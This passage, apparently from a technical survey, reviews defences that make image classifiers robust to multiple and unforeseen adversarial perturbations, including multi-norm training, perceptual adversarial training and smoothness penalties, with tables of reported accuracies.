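maxₚ [ max over δ in Δₚ of ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

where Δₚ is the perturbation set for norm p. If the three attacks raise the loss on an image to 2.0, 0.5 and 1.1, averaging gives 1.2 and trains on all three altered images. Taking the maximum gives 2.0 and trains only on the most harmful one. The maximum is closer to what union accuracy measures, but it throws away two attacks that took just as long to compute.

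Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combine the norms inside the search. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current altered image.
2. Use it to take an ℓ∞ step, an ℓ2 step and an ℓ1 step, and project each result into the perturbation set for its norm.
3. Keep whichever of the three results has the highest loss.

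The search can therefore begin with ℓ∞ steps and switch to ℓ1 steps later. All three steps share one backward pass, so the method takes about twice as long as ordinary adversarial training rather than three times as long.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, reduce the cost further. Their extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT) runs one attack per batch, in either ℓ1 or ℓ∞, and never trains on ℓ2. It chooses the norm with probability

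errₚ / (err₁ + err∞)

where errₚ is the network's recent error rate under that attack. With error rates of 60% in ℓ1 and 40% in ℓ∞, about 60% of batches use ℓ1.

Croce and Hein also start from a network that already resists attacks in one norm. They took an 18-layer residual network trained on ℓ∞ attacks and trained it with each method for three more passes through CIFAR-10. The table shows the results. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1.

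| Further training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union accuracy | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 s |
| One random norm per batch | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 s |
| Average | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 s |
| Maximum | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 s |
| MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 s |
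| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 s |

The union accuracies of the last three methods differ by less than the typical variation between runs, so E-AT's main advantage is speed. When Croce and Hein trained from scratch, the maximum reached 44.0%, MSD 43.9% and E-AT 42.4%.

Maini and colleagues had reported a much larger advantage for MSD on CIFAR-10, with 47.0% union accuracy against 40.6% for averaging and 34.9% for the maximum. Their budgets were almost the same, so much of the gap probably came from tuning. They found the simpler methods hard to tune. On MNIST, the maximum exceeded 40% union accuracy with only a tenth of the settings they tried, while MSD exceeded 50% with about four in ten.

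Fine-tuning makes the approach practical for large networks. With three passes of fine-tuning, Croce and Hein raised the union accuracy of a 70-layer wide residual network from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, with different perturbation budgets, a single pass raised the union accuracy of a small image transformer from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%. The starting network must already be robust, because fine-tuning an ordinary one gave poor results.

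Training on one attack after another can also undo earlier gains. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned the same 70-layer network on ℓ1 attacks alone, its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, but its ℓ∞ accuracy fell to 33.9%.

### When robustness to one attack excludes robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that in some problems no classifier can resist two kinds of attack at once, however it is trained. They use an artificial problem with two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

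- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀, which is at least one half, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

With d = 10,000 and α = 3, η is 0.03, so a single weak feature gives almost no information about the class. The sum of all 10,000 has a mean of +300 or −300, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 99.9% of the time.

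An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can barely affect this classifier, since the sum moves by at most 2. But an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can lower every weak feature by 0.06, which moves the sum by 600 and turns a typical +1 input into a typical −1 input. If a classifier uses only x₀, changes of 0.06 can't reverse its answer, but the ℓ1 attacker can flip it by using the whole budget on x₀.

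Using both kinds of feature doesn't help. Take an input whose strong feature is −1 and whose weak features average +0.03. An ℓ1 attacker could have made it from a +1 input by flipping the strong feature, and an ℓ∞ attacker could have made it from a −1 input by raising all the weak ones. The classifier can give only one answer, so one of the attackers succeeds. Tramèr and Boneh prove that with budgets of 2η in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ1, the average error under the two attacks is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

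Their result on ℓ∞ changes and shifts comes from almost the same problem. If the attacker can move the strong feature to N positions, the average error is at least 50% minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

The proofs depend on a single strong feature, weak features that are independent of one another, and budgets just large enough to reverse each kind of feature. With smaller budgets, one classifier may resist both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh say that their distribution is much simpler than real data and does not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

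Their experiments on real images found a much milder conflict. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and about 7.8 in ℓ1, a network trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations reached 71.0% accuracy against them, and one trained only on ℓ1 perturbations reached 66.2% against those. A network that matched both could have a union accuracy of at most 66.2%. Training on the maximum reached 61.1%, about five percentage points less. That network classified all its training images correctly under attack, so part of the gap may come from memorising the training set rather than from an unavoidable conflict.

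On MNIST, the union accuracy for all three norms was only about 52%, partly because of gradient masking. Most pixels in a digit image are black, and the network learned filters that ignore pixel values below about 0.3, the ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels above that threshold, but the gradient is zero until a pixel crosses it, so PGD doesn't find the change, while gradient-free attacks do. Training on PGD in several norms can therefore lower the training loss by making adversarial examples harder for PGD to find, even though PGD is a strong attack in ℓ∞.

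### Unseen attacks that lie between the trained ones

E-AT never trains on ℓ2 attacks, but its ℓ2 accuracy in the table is about the same as that of the methods that do. Croce and Hein explain this with geometry. If no change in the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ set moves an image across a linear classifier's flat decision boundary, then no weighted average of those changes does either. At the CIFAR-10 budgets, the two sets together contain every ℓ2 change only up to a length of 0.22, but their weighted averages include every ℓ2 change up to about 0.6, which covers the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

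Neural networks aren't linear, so Croce and Hein tested the rule by varying the two budgets while keeping their product constant. Under the rule, ℓ2 protection should then stay about the same, and the measured ℓ2 robustness hardly changed. Maini and colleagues removed ℓ2 perturbations from MSD training on MNIST and lost only about two percentage points of ℓ2 accuracy. That evidence is weaker because this test used only PGD, which can miss adversarial examples on MNIST.

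The geometric argument fails for attacks that move the image. Tramèr and Boneh built attacks that split the budget between two kinds of change, such as half the allowed rotation and shift plus half the allowed ℓ∞ noise. They attacked networks trained on the maximum of the same two kinds of change:

| Dataset | Attacks used in training | Union accuracy | Accuracy under mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
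| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |

An attacker gains little by combining perturbations from two norms, as the flat-boundary argument predicts, but gains much more by combining noise with movement, even though the training data included both at full strength. A designer who correctly lists every kind of attack may therefore still leave the model vulnerable to combinations of them.

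### Training on a learned distance

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) avoids the list. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, aim to train against every change that people wouldn't notice, whatever its form. Nobody can compute that set exactly, so they approximate it with LPIPS, a distance based on the internal features of an image network:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

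Here φ(x) lists the network's activations for image x, rescaled so that each layer's size doesn't dominate. The training objective is the usual min-max objective, except that the inner search covers all images x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. To search this set, PAT maximises

loss(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

so an image pays a penalty only when it goes beyond the limit. One version of PAT uses a separate network, AlexNet, to measure the distance. Another uses the network in training, so the distance itself changes as training proceeds. Either version takes little longer than ordinary adversarial training.

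To check the distance against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images for one second each, covering seven attacks at three strengths, and asked whether the images differed. The average AlexNet distance for an attack correlated with how often people noticed a difference (r = 0.94). This supports using LPIPS to compare kinds of attack, but an average can hide individual images on which the distance and human judgement disagree.

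The next table gives results for 50-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10. StAdv moves pixels slightly, and ReColorAdv changes an image's colours. Neither version of PAT used any of the four attacks that count towards union accuracy in training. The last column uses a separate attack that searches within the AlexNet distance.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union accuracy | Perceptual attack |
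|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Maximum of all four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, own features | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

PAT matches or beats a network trained on all four attacks, in about a quarter of the training time. The AlexNet version has the highest union accuracy but loses a good deal of clean accuracy. Choosing one of the four attacks at random for each batch gave a union accuracy of only 0.7%, although the same approach had worked at least as well as averaging when training on three norms. Methods of mixing norms that take little computation may not work for attacks that differ more.

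On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, PAT reached 32.5% union accuracy over five attacks, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training. The improvement came entirely from the StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks. Against the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG attacks, PAT did slightly worse than ℓ2 training.

These results are less conclusive than they look, for two reasons. First, PAT did better against StAdv and ReColorAdv on CIFAR-10 than networks trained specifically on each attack, which is surprising and may mean that those networks or the attacks were weak. Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack only for ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Second, they found that nearly all the images vulnerable to ℓ2 or StAdv attacks were also vulnerable to their perceptual attack. So although StAdv is a new algorithm for PAT, many of the changes it makes to images probably lie within or close to the set PAT trains on.

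A more basic objection is that LPIPS is a neural network and may have adversarial examples of its own. An attacker could look for an image that seems unchanged to a person but has a large LPIPS distance from the original, and PAT would never have trained on it. The human study included images from two attacks that search within an LPIPS limit, but it doesn't settle this because those attacks were designed to fool a classifier, not to make LPIPS disagree with human vision.

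PAT transfers to some narrower attacks but gives little protection against the full set of perturbations it was meant to cover. The perceptual attack, shown in the last column of the table, stays within the kind of set PAT trains on, yet it reduces the best CIFAR-10 network's score to 9.8% and the best ImageNet-100 network's score to 2.4%.

### Attacks outside every training set

Croce and Hein ran a harder test on CIFAR-10, with eight attacks that none of their networks had trained on. Three change only part of the image: a few scattered pixels (ℓ0), a patch, or a frame around the edge. The other five come from the 2019 benchmark by Kang and colleagues.

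| Attack | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ training | ℓ1 training | E-AT | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 79.1% | 82.6% |
| Scattered pixels | 0.1% | 7.3% | 40.9% | 39.5% | 23.3% |
| Patch | 8.1% | 21.6% | 41.3% | 37.7% | 37.9% |
| Frame | 2.6% | 26.2% | 21.1% | 30.5% | 21.7% |
| Fog | 47.3% | 36.0% | 35.6% | 34.8% | 53.5% |
| Snow | 3.9% | 35.9% | 20.6% | 33.4% | 25.6% |
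| Gabor noise | 35.0% | 52.5% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 41.8% |
| Elastic | 0.2% | 59.4% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 53.5% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 5.1% | 25.5% | 38.7% | 13.7% |
| Average of the eight | 12.2% | 30.5% | 34.9% | 40.4% | 33.9% |
| Union accuracy | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.6% | 15.9% | 8.0% |

E-AT has the best average, but the ℓ∞ or ℓ1 network does better on six of the eight attacks. E-AT's advantage comes mostly from combining the strengths of both, and only its frame and JPEG results are clearly better than those from training on either norm alone. Some of the attacks also resemble the perturbations used in training. An ℓ1 attacker changes a few pixels a lot, which explains why ℓ1 training already helps so much against scattered pixels and patches.

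E-AT's union accuracy is 15.9%, so an attacker who may use any of the eight perturbations still succeeds on about 84% of images. That accuracy is only a little above the 10% that a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. Against fog, E-AT does even worse than the ordinary network.

PAT's lower score isn't directly comparable because PAT used a different architecture and targets unnoticeable changes, while patches and frames are often visible. Still, the result shows that PAT has no general advantage against visible changes that don't alter what the picture shows.

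### Generalist++

A more recent approach trains a separate network for each attack and merges them. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, give each copy of a network its own task, such as resisting ℓ∞ attacks, resisting ℓ2 attacks or classifying clean images. A shared network keeps a running average of the copies' weights. With two copies, each update is

θ ← 0.999 θ + 0.001 ( γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂ )

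where θ₁ and θ₂ are the copies' weights and γ sets how much each one counts. After a long period of separate training, the copies periodically restart from the shared weights so that they don't drift too far apart. Only the shared network is needed at the end, so the finished model is no larger than usual. But every copy needs its own training step, so covering two norms takes roughly twice the computation of ordinary adversarial training.

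Wang and colleagues used AutoAttack to test the version for ℓ∞ and ℓ2. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer residual network reached 46.2% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 65.1% against ℓ2 attacks, compared with 46.1% and 59.0% for MSD. A wide residual network reached 53.3% and 68.1%, compared with 46.7% and 67.1% for MSD. The "union" score of 55.7% they report for the smaller network is the mean of its two accuracies. Its true union accuracy can't exceed the lower of the two, 46.2%.

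These gains are on attacks included in the training mix, and they may be overstated because the E-AT baseline performed worse than originally reported. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an 18-layer network trained with E-AT had 35.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 72.7% on clean images. Croce and Hein had reported 43.0% and 81.9% for the same type of network at the same ℓ∞ budget. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues compared their method only with single-norm training, and the improvements were about one to two percentage points for a 50-layer network.

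The test of Generalist++ on unseen perturbations used common corruptions, not attacks. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the smaller network's accuracy was 76.4% with the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 version and 75.2% with ordinary adversarial training. A version that replaced the ℓ2 task with clean images reached 77.7%. The gain therefore seems to come more from higher clean accuracy than from training on a second norm. These results don't show whether Generalist++ resists an attack that it hasn't trained on.

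### Is training on a broader set still supervised?

All these methods can be called supervised because they add adversarial examples to the training data, which is how the San Diego group defined supervised defences. The designer also still decides what an attacker may do, by choosing the norms and budgets or the limit on the learned distance. The group's complaint that supervised defences only partly stop attacks of a different pattern fits the results for E-AT and PAT well.

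The case against applies mainly to PAT. The group objected to fitting particular perturbation patterns, and PAT doesn't specify one. It limits perturbations using features that a network learned from ordinary images, much as a purifier relies on a model of normal data. PAT also treats whatever people don't notice as irrelevant to the label, which is close to removing nuisance variables.

The first view fits the training procedure better, because at every step PAT looks for images that fool the current network, and it never removes anything from the input. But knowing that a defence is supervised doesn't tell a designer which unseen attacks it will stop. E-AT is clearly supervised, yet it resists ℓ2 attacks it never trained on, because they lie between the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks it did train on.

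## Does added smoothness help against attacks nobody trained on?

A designer can train a network on one attack and add a penalty that makes the network smoother, instead of adding more attacks to the training mix. If attacks of every kind exploit sharp changes in the output, the penalty should also help against attacks missing from training. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) made the closest controlled comparison, training networks on a single attack, with and without a penalty, and testing them on other attacks. The penalties helped a lot against a few attacks and very little against most others. An attacker free to choose among twelve attacks still made every penalised network misclassify more than nine in ten images.

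### Why smoothness might carry over

The motivation for the penalty is a limit on how much a network's loss can differ between two attacks. Let h(x) be the logits for image x, and let C₁ and C₂ be the perturbation sets of the two attacks. If the loss changes by at most M per unit of change in the logits, then

average loss under attack 1 − average loss under attack 2 ≤ M · (d₁ + d₂) + D

where d₁ is the average over n images of

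max over x′ in C₁(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

and d₂ is the same quantity for C₂. D allows for the limited number of images. If the loss always lies between 0 and B, the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − ρ for D = B√(ln(2/ρ)/(2n)). With B = 1, 10,000 images and ρ = 0.05, D is about 0.014.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Each attack finds its own worst version of an image, and the losses on these two versions differ by at most M times the distance between their logits. That distance is at most the sum of their distances from the clean image's logits, which is at most d₁ + d₂ on average.

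Suppose M is 1, the known attack can move the logits by 2 on average, and the unknown attack can move them by 5. Ignoring D, the losses differ by at most 7. A penalty that halves the movement under the known attack lowers this limit only to 6, because training cannot directly reduce the 5 from the unknown attack. The penalty therefore helps much only if it also reduces movement under the unknown attack, and the inequality doesn't establish that it does.

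The inequality also limits only the gap between two losses, which is zero even for a useless network that gives every image the same logits. It requires a loss that changes at a limited rate and has a fixed maximum, and these conditions are hard to meet together. Cross-entropy changes at a limited rate but has no fixed maximum, and a simple count of errors has a maximum but jumps at the decision boundary.

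An earlier study tackled the question of carry-over directly. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, considered an attacker whose perturbation set contains everything the designer trained on and more. They defined the variation of a network over a perturbation set N as

V(N) = average over images of max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂

and proved that the extra loss under the larger set T is at most a constant times V(T). The designer can measure only V(S), the variation over the training set of perturbations S. Reducing it helps if there is an increasing function s, with s(0) = 0, such that V(T) ≤ s(V(S)) for every network the designer might train. Dai and colleagues call s an expansion function.

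For linear networks, a limit on variation under an attack in one norm implies a limit under an attack in any other norm. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the ℓ∞ attack can change an image by up to about 3.5 times the ℓ2 distance that the ℓ2 attack allows. A linear network's variation under the ℓ∞ attack is therefore at most about 3.5 times its variation under the ℓ2 attack, so halving the ℓ2 variation also halves the limit on the ℓ∞ variation.

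No such function exists if S contains only the clean image, because V(S) is then zero for every network, however steep. Penalties that measure slopes only at clean images have a milder form of the same problem.

For deep networks, the evidence is empirical. For each of two training norms, the 2022 study measured variation in 315 saved versions of adversarially trained 18-layer residual networks. In every case, variation over the larger set stayed below a straight line with a modest slope. But the measurements covered only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, so they don't show why smoothness would help against an attack that moves pixels or changes colours. Dai and colleagues say that the bounds can be loose and it is unclear whether an expansion function exists for neural networks.

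### Four penalties

The 2025 study compared four penalties, each of which adds λ times an average distance between logits to the adversarial training loss:

- The adversarial ℓ2 penalty uses the distance between the logits of the clean image and those of the allowed image that moves them furthest.
- The variation penalty uses the largest distance between the logits of any two allowed images.
- The uniform noise penalty uses the distance between the logits of the clean image and those of a copy with uniform random noise.
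- The Gaussian noise penalty does the same with normally distributed noise.

The "ℓ2" in the first name refers to the distance between logits, so a designer can use this penalty with any training attack. It is close to the smoothness term in TRADES, which compares probabilities instead of logits. The variation penalty is between one and two times the adversarial ℓ2 penalty, because the logits of two allowed images can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the clean image's logits. Computing either penalty requires searching the training attack's perturbation set, which Dai and colleagues did with a single gradient step to save time.

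The noise penalties need no search, but they use points much further from the image. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.2. If this is on the same 0-to-1 scale as the attack budgets, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 11 from the original in ℓ2 distance, over 20 times the ℓ2 budget used in training.

### A large gain over four attacks

In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 using only ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, then tested the networks on that attack and three others: ℓ∞ at 8/255, StAdv and ReColorAdv. The adversarial ℓ2 penalty had a strength λ of 1.

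| Training | Clean | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Average of the four | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 attacks | 91.17% | 69.70% | 28.41% | 2.08% | 44.94% | 36.28% | 1.24% |
| ℓ2 attacks with penalty | 89.43% | 69.84% | 34.00% | 48.23% | 65.46% | 54.38% | 31.27% |

The penalty raised union accuracy from almost nothing to nearly a third, while clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points and accuracy against the training attack did not fall. It is less clear how much computation the penalty adds. The main results list 17.2 hours of training with the penalty and 8.7 without, while the appendix lists 11.2 and 8.4 hours for what appear to be the same networks.

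The largest gains were measured with the weakest tests. The gains of 46 percentage points against StAdv and 21 against ReColorAdv each rest on a single gradient search with 20 steps. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ figures come from AutoAttack, which confirms a gain of about 6 points in ℓ∞. There is no direct sign of gradient masking, but ruling it out would require a stronger search or one that doesn't use gradients.

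### A much smaller gain over twelve

Dai and colleagues also ran a broader test that added the eight main attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark, such as glitch and pixelation. The table gives each penalty's strength in brackets.

| Training attack and penalty | Clean | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Average of the eight benchmark attacks | Average of all twelve | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
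| ℓ2, none | 91.1% | 70.0% | 29.4% | 0.8% | 33.7% | 49.6% | 44.3% | 0.1% |
| ℓ2, variation (0.2) | 90.0% | 70.4% | 34.6% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 52.5% | 48.9% | 5.4% |
| ℓ2, adversarial ℓ2 (0.5) | 89.6% | 70.3% | 34.2% | 17.4% | 51.0% | 51.8% | 48.9% | 5.9% |
| ℓ2, uniform noise (5) | 88.3% | 66.7% | 27.4% | 26.2% | 60.2% | 51.2% | 49.2% | 6.2% |
| ℓ2, Gaussian noise (0.5) | 86.9% | 68.2% | 32.0% | 16.5% | 58.3% | 52.1% | 49.3% | 4.2% |
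| ℓ∞, none | 85.5% | 59.4% | 51.0% | 6.3% | 56.3% | 51.4% | 48.7% | 1.3% |
| ℓ∞, variation (0.2) | 82.6% | 58.4% | 51.5% | 19.0% | 62.1% | 51.9% | 50.5% | 5.1% |
| ℓ∞, adversarial ℓ2 (0.5) | 83.2% | 58.2% | 51.5% | 19.5% | 61.0% | 51.3% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
| ℓ∞, uniform noise (5) | 78.0% | 60.3% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 70.0% | 50.8% | 51.6% | 8.4% |
| ℓ∞, Gaussian noise (0.5) | 80.7% | 59.7% | 46.1% | 34.6% | 70.5% | 51.7% | 52.1% | 6.3% |

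Every penalty raised the average over all twelve attacks, but StAdv and ReColorAdv account for most of the increase. Over the eight benchmark attacks, the penalties added between 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points to the ℓ2 network's average and changed the ℓ∞ network's average by no more than 0.6 points in either direction. Uniform noise raised the ℓ∞ network's StAdv accuracy by 36 points, but lowered its accuracy by 10 points against the ℓ∞ attack it had trained on, by 9 against glitch and by more than 7 on clean images.

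The average weights all attacks equally, although they differ greatly in strength. At the chosen settings, the unpenalised ℓ2 network has 80% accuracy against glitch and less than 1% against StAdv. High accuracy against mild attacks therefore keeps the average up even when one attack defeats the network completely.

Union accuracy counts an image only if the network withstands all twelve attacks on it, so it can't exceed accuracy under the most damaging attack. For the unpenalised ℓ∞ network, that attack is StAdv, at 6.3%. With uniform noise, accuracy under StAdv is 42.3%, but accuracy under pixelation is only 26.6%, so union accuracy can't exceed 26.6%. It is actually 8.4%, because different attacks succeed on different images.

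These results differ from those of the four-attack test partly because the penalty's strength was 1 there and at most 0.5 here for the adversarial ℓ2 penalty. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the ℓ2 network's StAdv accuracy from 2.3% to 17.4% and its union accuracy from 0.7% to 5.9%, so a strength of 1 might have done even better.

Differences in the attacks may also contribute to the jump from 2% to 48%. An ℓ∞ network with the adversarial ℓ2 penalty has a clean accuracy of 83.18% in both sets of results, so it is probably the same network, but its StAdv accuracy is 34.8% in one set and 19.5% in the other. If it is the same network, the StAdv figures depend heavily on how the attack is run.

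### The variation penalty in the earlier study

Results in the 2022 study were similar, with larger losses of clean accuracy. Dai and colleagues trained networks on ℓ2 attacks of 0.5 or ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, then measured union accuracy over the training attack, ℓ∞ at 12/255, ℓ2 at 1, StAdv and ReColorAdv. In the table, the first figure in each pair is without the variation penalty and the second is with it.

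| Dataset and network | Training attack | Penalty strength | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer residual | ℓ2 | 1 | 88.5%, 85.2% | 0.3%, 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer residual | ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 82.8%, 72.9% | 2.5%, 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual | ℓ∞ | 0.7 | 85.9%, 72.7% | 1.1%, 14.7% |
| ImageNette, 18-layer residual | ℓ2 | 1 | 88.9%, 85.2% | 0.0%, 6.8% |
| ImageNette, 18-layer residual | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 80.6%, 78.0% | 25.7%, 31.8% |
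| CIFAR-100, 18-layer residual | ℓ2 | 0.75 | 60.9%, 51.5% | 0.4%, 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer residual | ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 54.9%, 49.0% | 2.4%, 3.5% |

ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Union accuracy rose in every row, but on CIFAR-10 the wide network gained 14 percentage points of union accuracy and lost 13 of clean accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 the losses were much larger than the gains. Dai and colleagues suggest that a smoother decision boundary may stop the network from fitting some images well. Neither study used more than 100 classes, so it is unknown whether the trade-off would be better or worse on the full ImageNet.

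The most useful result came from adding the variation penalty to perceptual adversarial training (PAT). With a limit of 1 on the learned distance, the AlexNet version of PAT had a clean accuracy of 71.6% and a union accuracy of 27.8%. With half that limit, clean accuracy was 86.6% and union accuracy 2.1%. Adding the penalty at the smaller limit gave 85.1% clean accuracy and 24.9% union accuracy, which are 13.5 points higher and 2.9 points lower than at the larger limit. Accuracy against both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks fell by about 7 points, so the gain in union accuracy again came from better accuracy against StAdv and ReColorAdv.

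The penalty also reduced PAT's main weakness, its low accuracy under an attack that searches within the learned distance. At the larger limit, accuracy under this attack rose from 9.8% to 30.8%. A second attack that searches within the same distance left the penalised network with 56.9% accuracy. The two search methods gave results 26 points apart, so a better one might lower the 30.8% further.

### Smoothing without adversarial training

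In all these comparisons, the penalised networks also trained on adversarial examples, so the results show only what smoothness adds to a supervised defence. They can't establish how well an unsupervised defence would work alone.

One set of experiments in the 2025 study comes closer to answering this question, because the networks were trained on attacks that have little to do with pixel norms. A network trained only on elastic warps had 1.3% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack and almost none under ℓ∞, so any robustness to those two attacks that appears after adding a penalty must come mostly from the penalty.

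| Penalty added to training on elastic warps | Clean | Elastic | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 79.5% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial ℓ2 (0.5) | 92.6% | 80.3% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Uniform noise (2) | 67.8% | 51.3% | 43.7% | 17.8% | 4.6% |

The adversarial ℓ2 penalty smoothed the network against warps but left it almost as vulnerable to norm attacks as before. Smoothness against one set of perturbations evidently doesn't extend to every other set. Random noise, which perturbs inputs in all directions, gave real protection in both norms, but it lowered clean accuracy by 26 percentage points and accuracy against the attack the network had trained on by 28, losses that few designers would accept.

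The same pattern appears for other narrow training attacks. Networks trained on snow, wood grain, glitch or polygons attacks had zero union accuracy at every strength of the adversarial ℓ2 penalty. A designer who adds this penalty still has to choose a broad training attack, such as an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack.

Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, smoothed networks without using adversarial examples. They argue that networks are vulnerable because most of the input space contains no training data, so the decision boundary can pass close to the data that does exist. They add Gaussian noise to the training images to generate unlabelled points across a wide area around them, and penalise the Jacobian at those points as well as at the training images. This addresses the weakness of penalties that measure slopes only at training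 images.

Paknezhad and colleagues report that their method placed the decision boundary further from the images than the Jacobian penalty alone did, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. They also found noisy copies almost as effective as unlabelled images from other datasets. Distance to the boundary is a reasonable measure of how much an attacker must change the pixels, but it gives little information about warps or changes of colour. The evidence for the gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues has a similar gap. Their penalty came close to adversarial training on ImageNet using only clean images, but the main tests used the ℓ∞ norm it was designed for. These results don't show how such networks compare with adversarially trained ones when the attacker can change the type of perturbation.

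### Updating a network when new attacks appear

A designer who can't anticipate an attack may still be able to respond to it. Dai and colleagues developed their penalty mainly for this purpose. They start with a network trained on one attack and fine-tune it for ten passes through the data each time a new attack becomes known. But a network tends to lose its resistance to old attacks as it learns to resist new ones.

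CIFAR-10 networks trained on ℓ2 attacks were fine-tuned on StAdv, then ℓ∞, then ReColorAdv attacks. Without a penalty, fine-tuning on StAdv alone cut accuracy against ℓ2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the adversarial ℓ2 penalty in both initial training and fine-tuning, that accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. When ℓ∞ attacks followed, accuracy against StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.2% without the penalty and from 61.5% to 47.3% with it.

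The penalty slows this forgetting but does not prevent it. A network trained on four attacks in turn, each time on only the newest, ended with a union accuracy of 2.5% without the penalty and 19.2% with it. Continuing to train on the old attacks worked better. With Croce and Hein's method, which picks one attack per batch and favours those with high error rates, union accuracy was 29.4% without the penalty and 34.9% with it.

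Fine-tuning can also make a network less robust to attacks it has not yet been trained on. The first penalised network had 34.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, which it had not been trained on. After fine-tuning on StAdv alone, this fell to 21.4%, and union accuracy over all four attacks fell from 31.3% to 21.1%. Fixing one weakness may therefore worsen another, and a designer would notice only by testing against attacks outside the training mix.

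The benefit of the penalty varies a good deal between datasets and starting attacks. The table gives union accuracy after all four attacks. The last column gives results for networks trained from scratch on the most harmful of the four attacks for each image.

| Dataset | First attack | Fine-tuning, no penalty | Fine-tuning with penalty | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 29.4% | 34.9% | 37.4% |
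| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 37.2% | 38.2% | 37.4% |
| ImageNette | ℓ2 | 36.3% | 42.6% | 55.3% |
| ImageNette | ℓ∞ | 50.6% | 52.0% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 10.6% | 8.1% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 15.8% | 16.0% | 19.2% |

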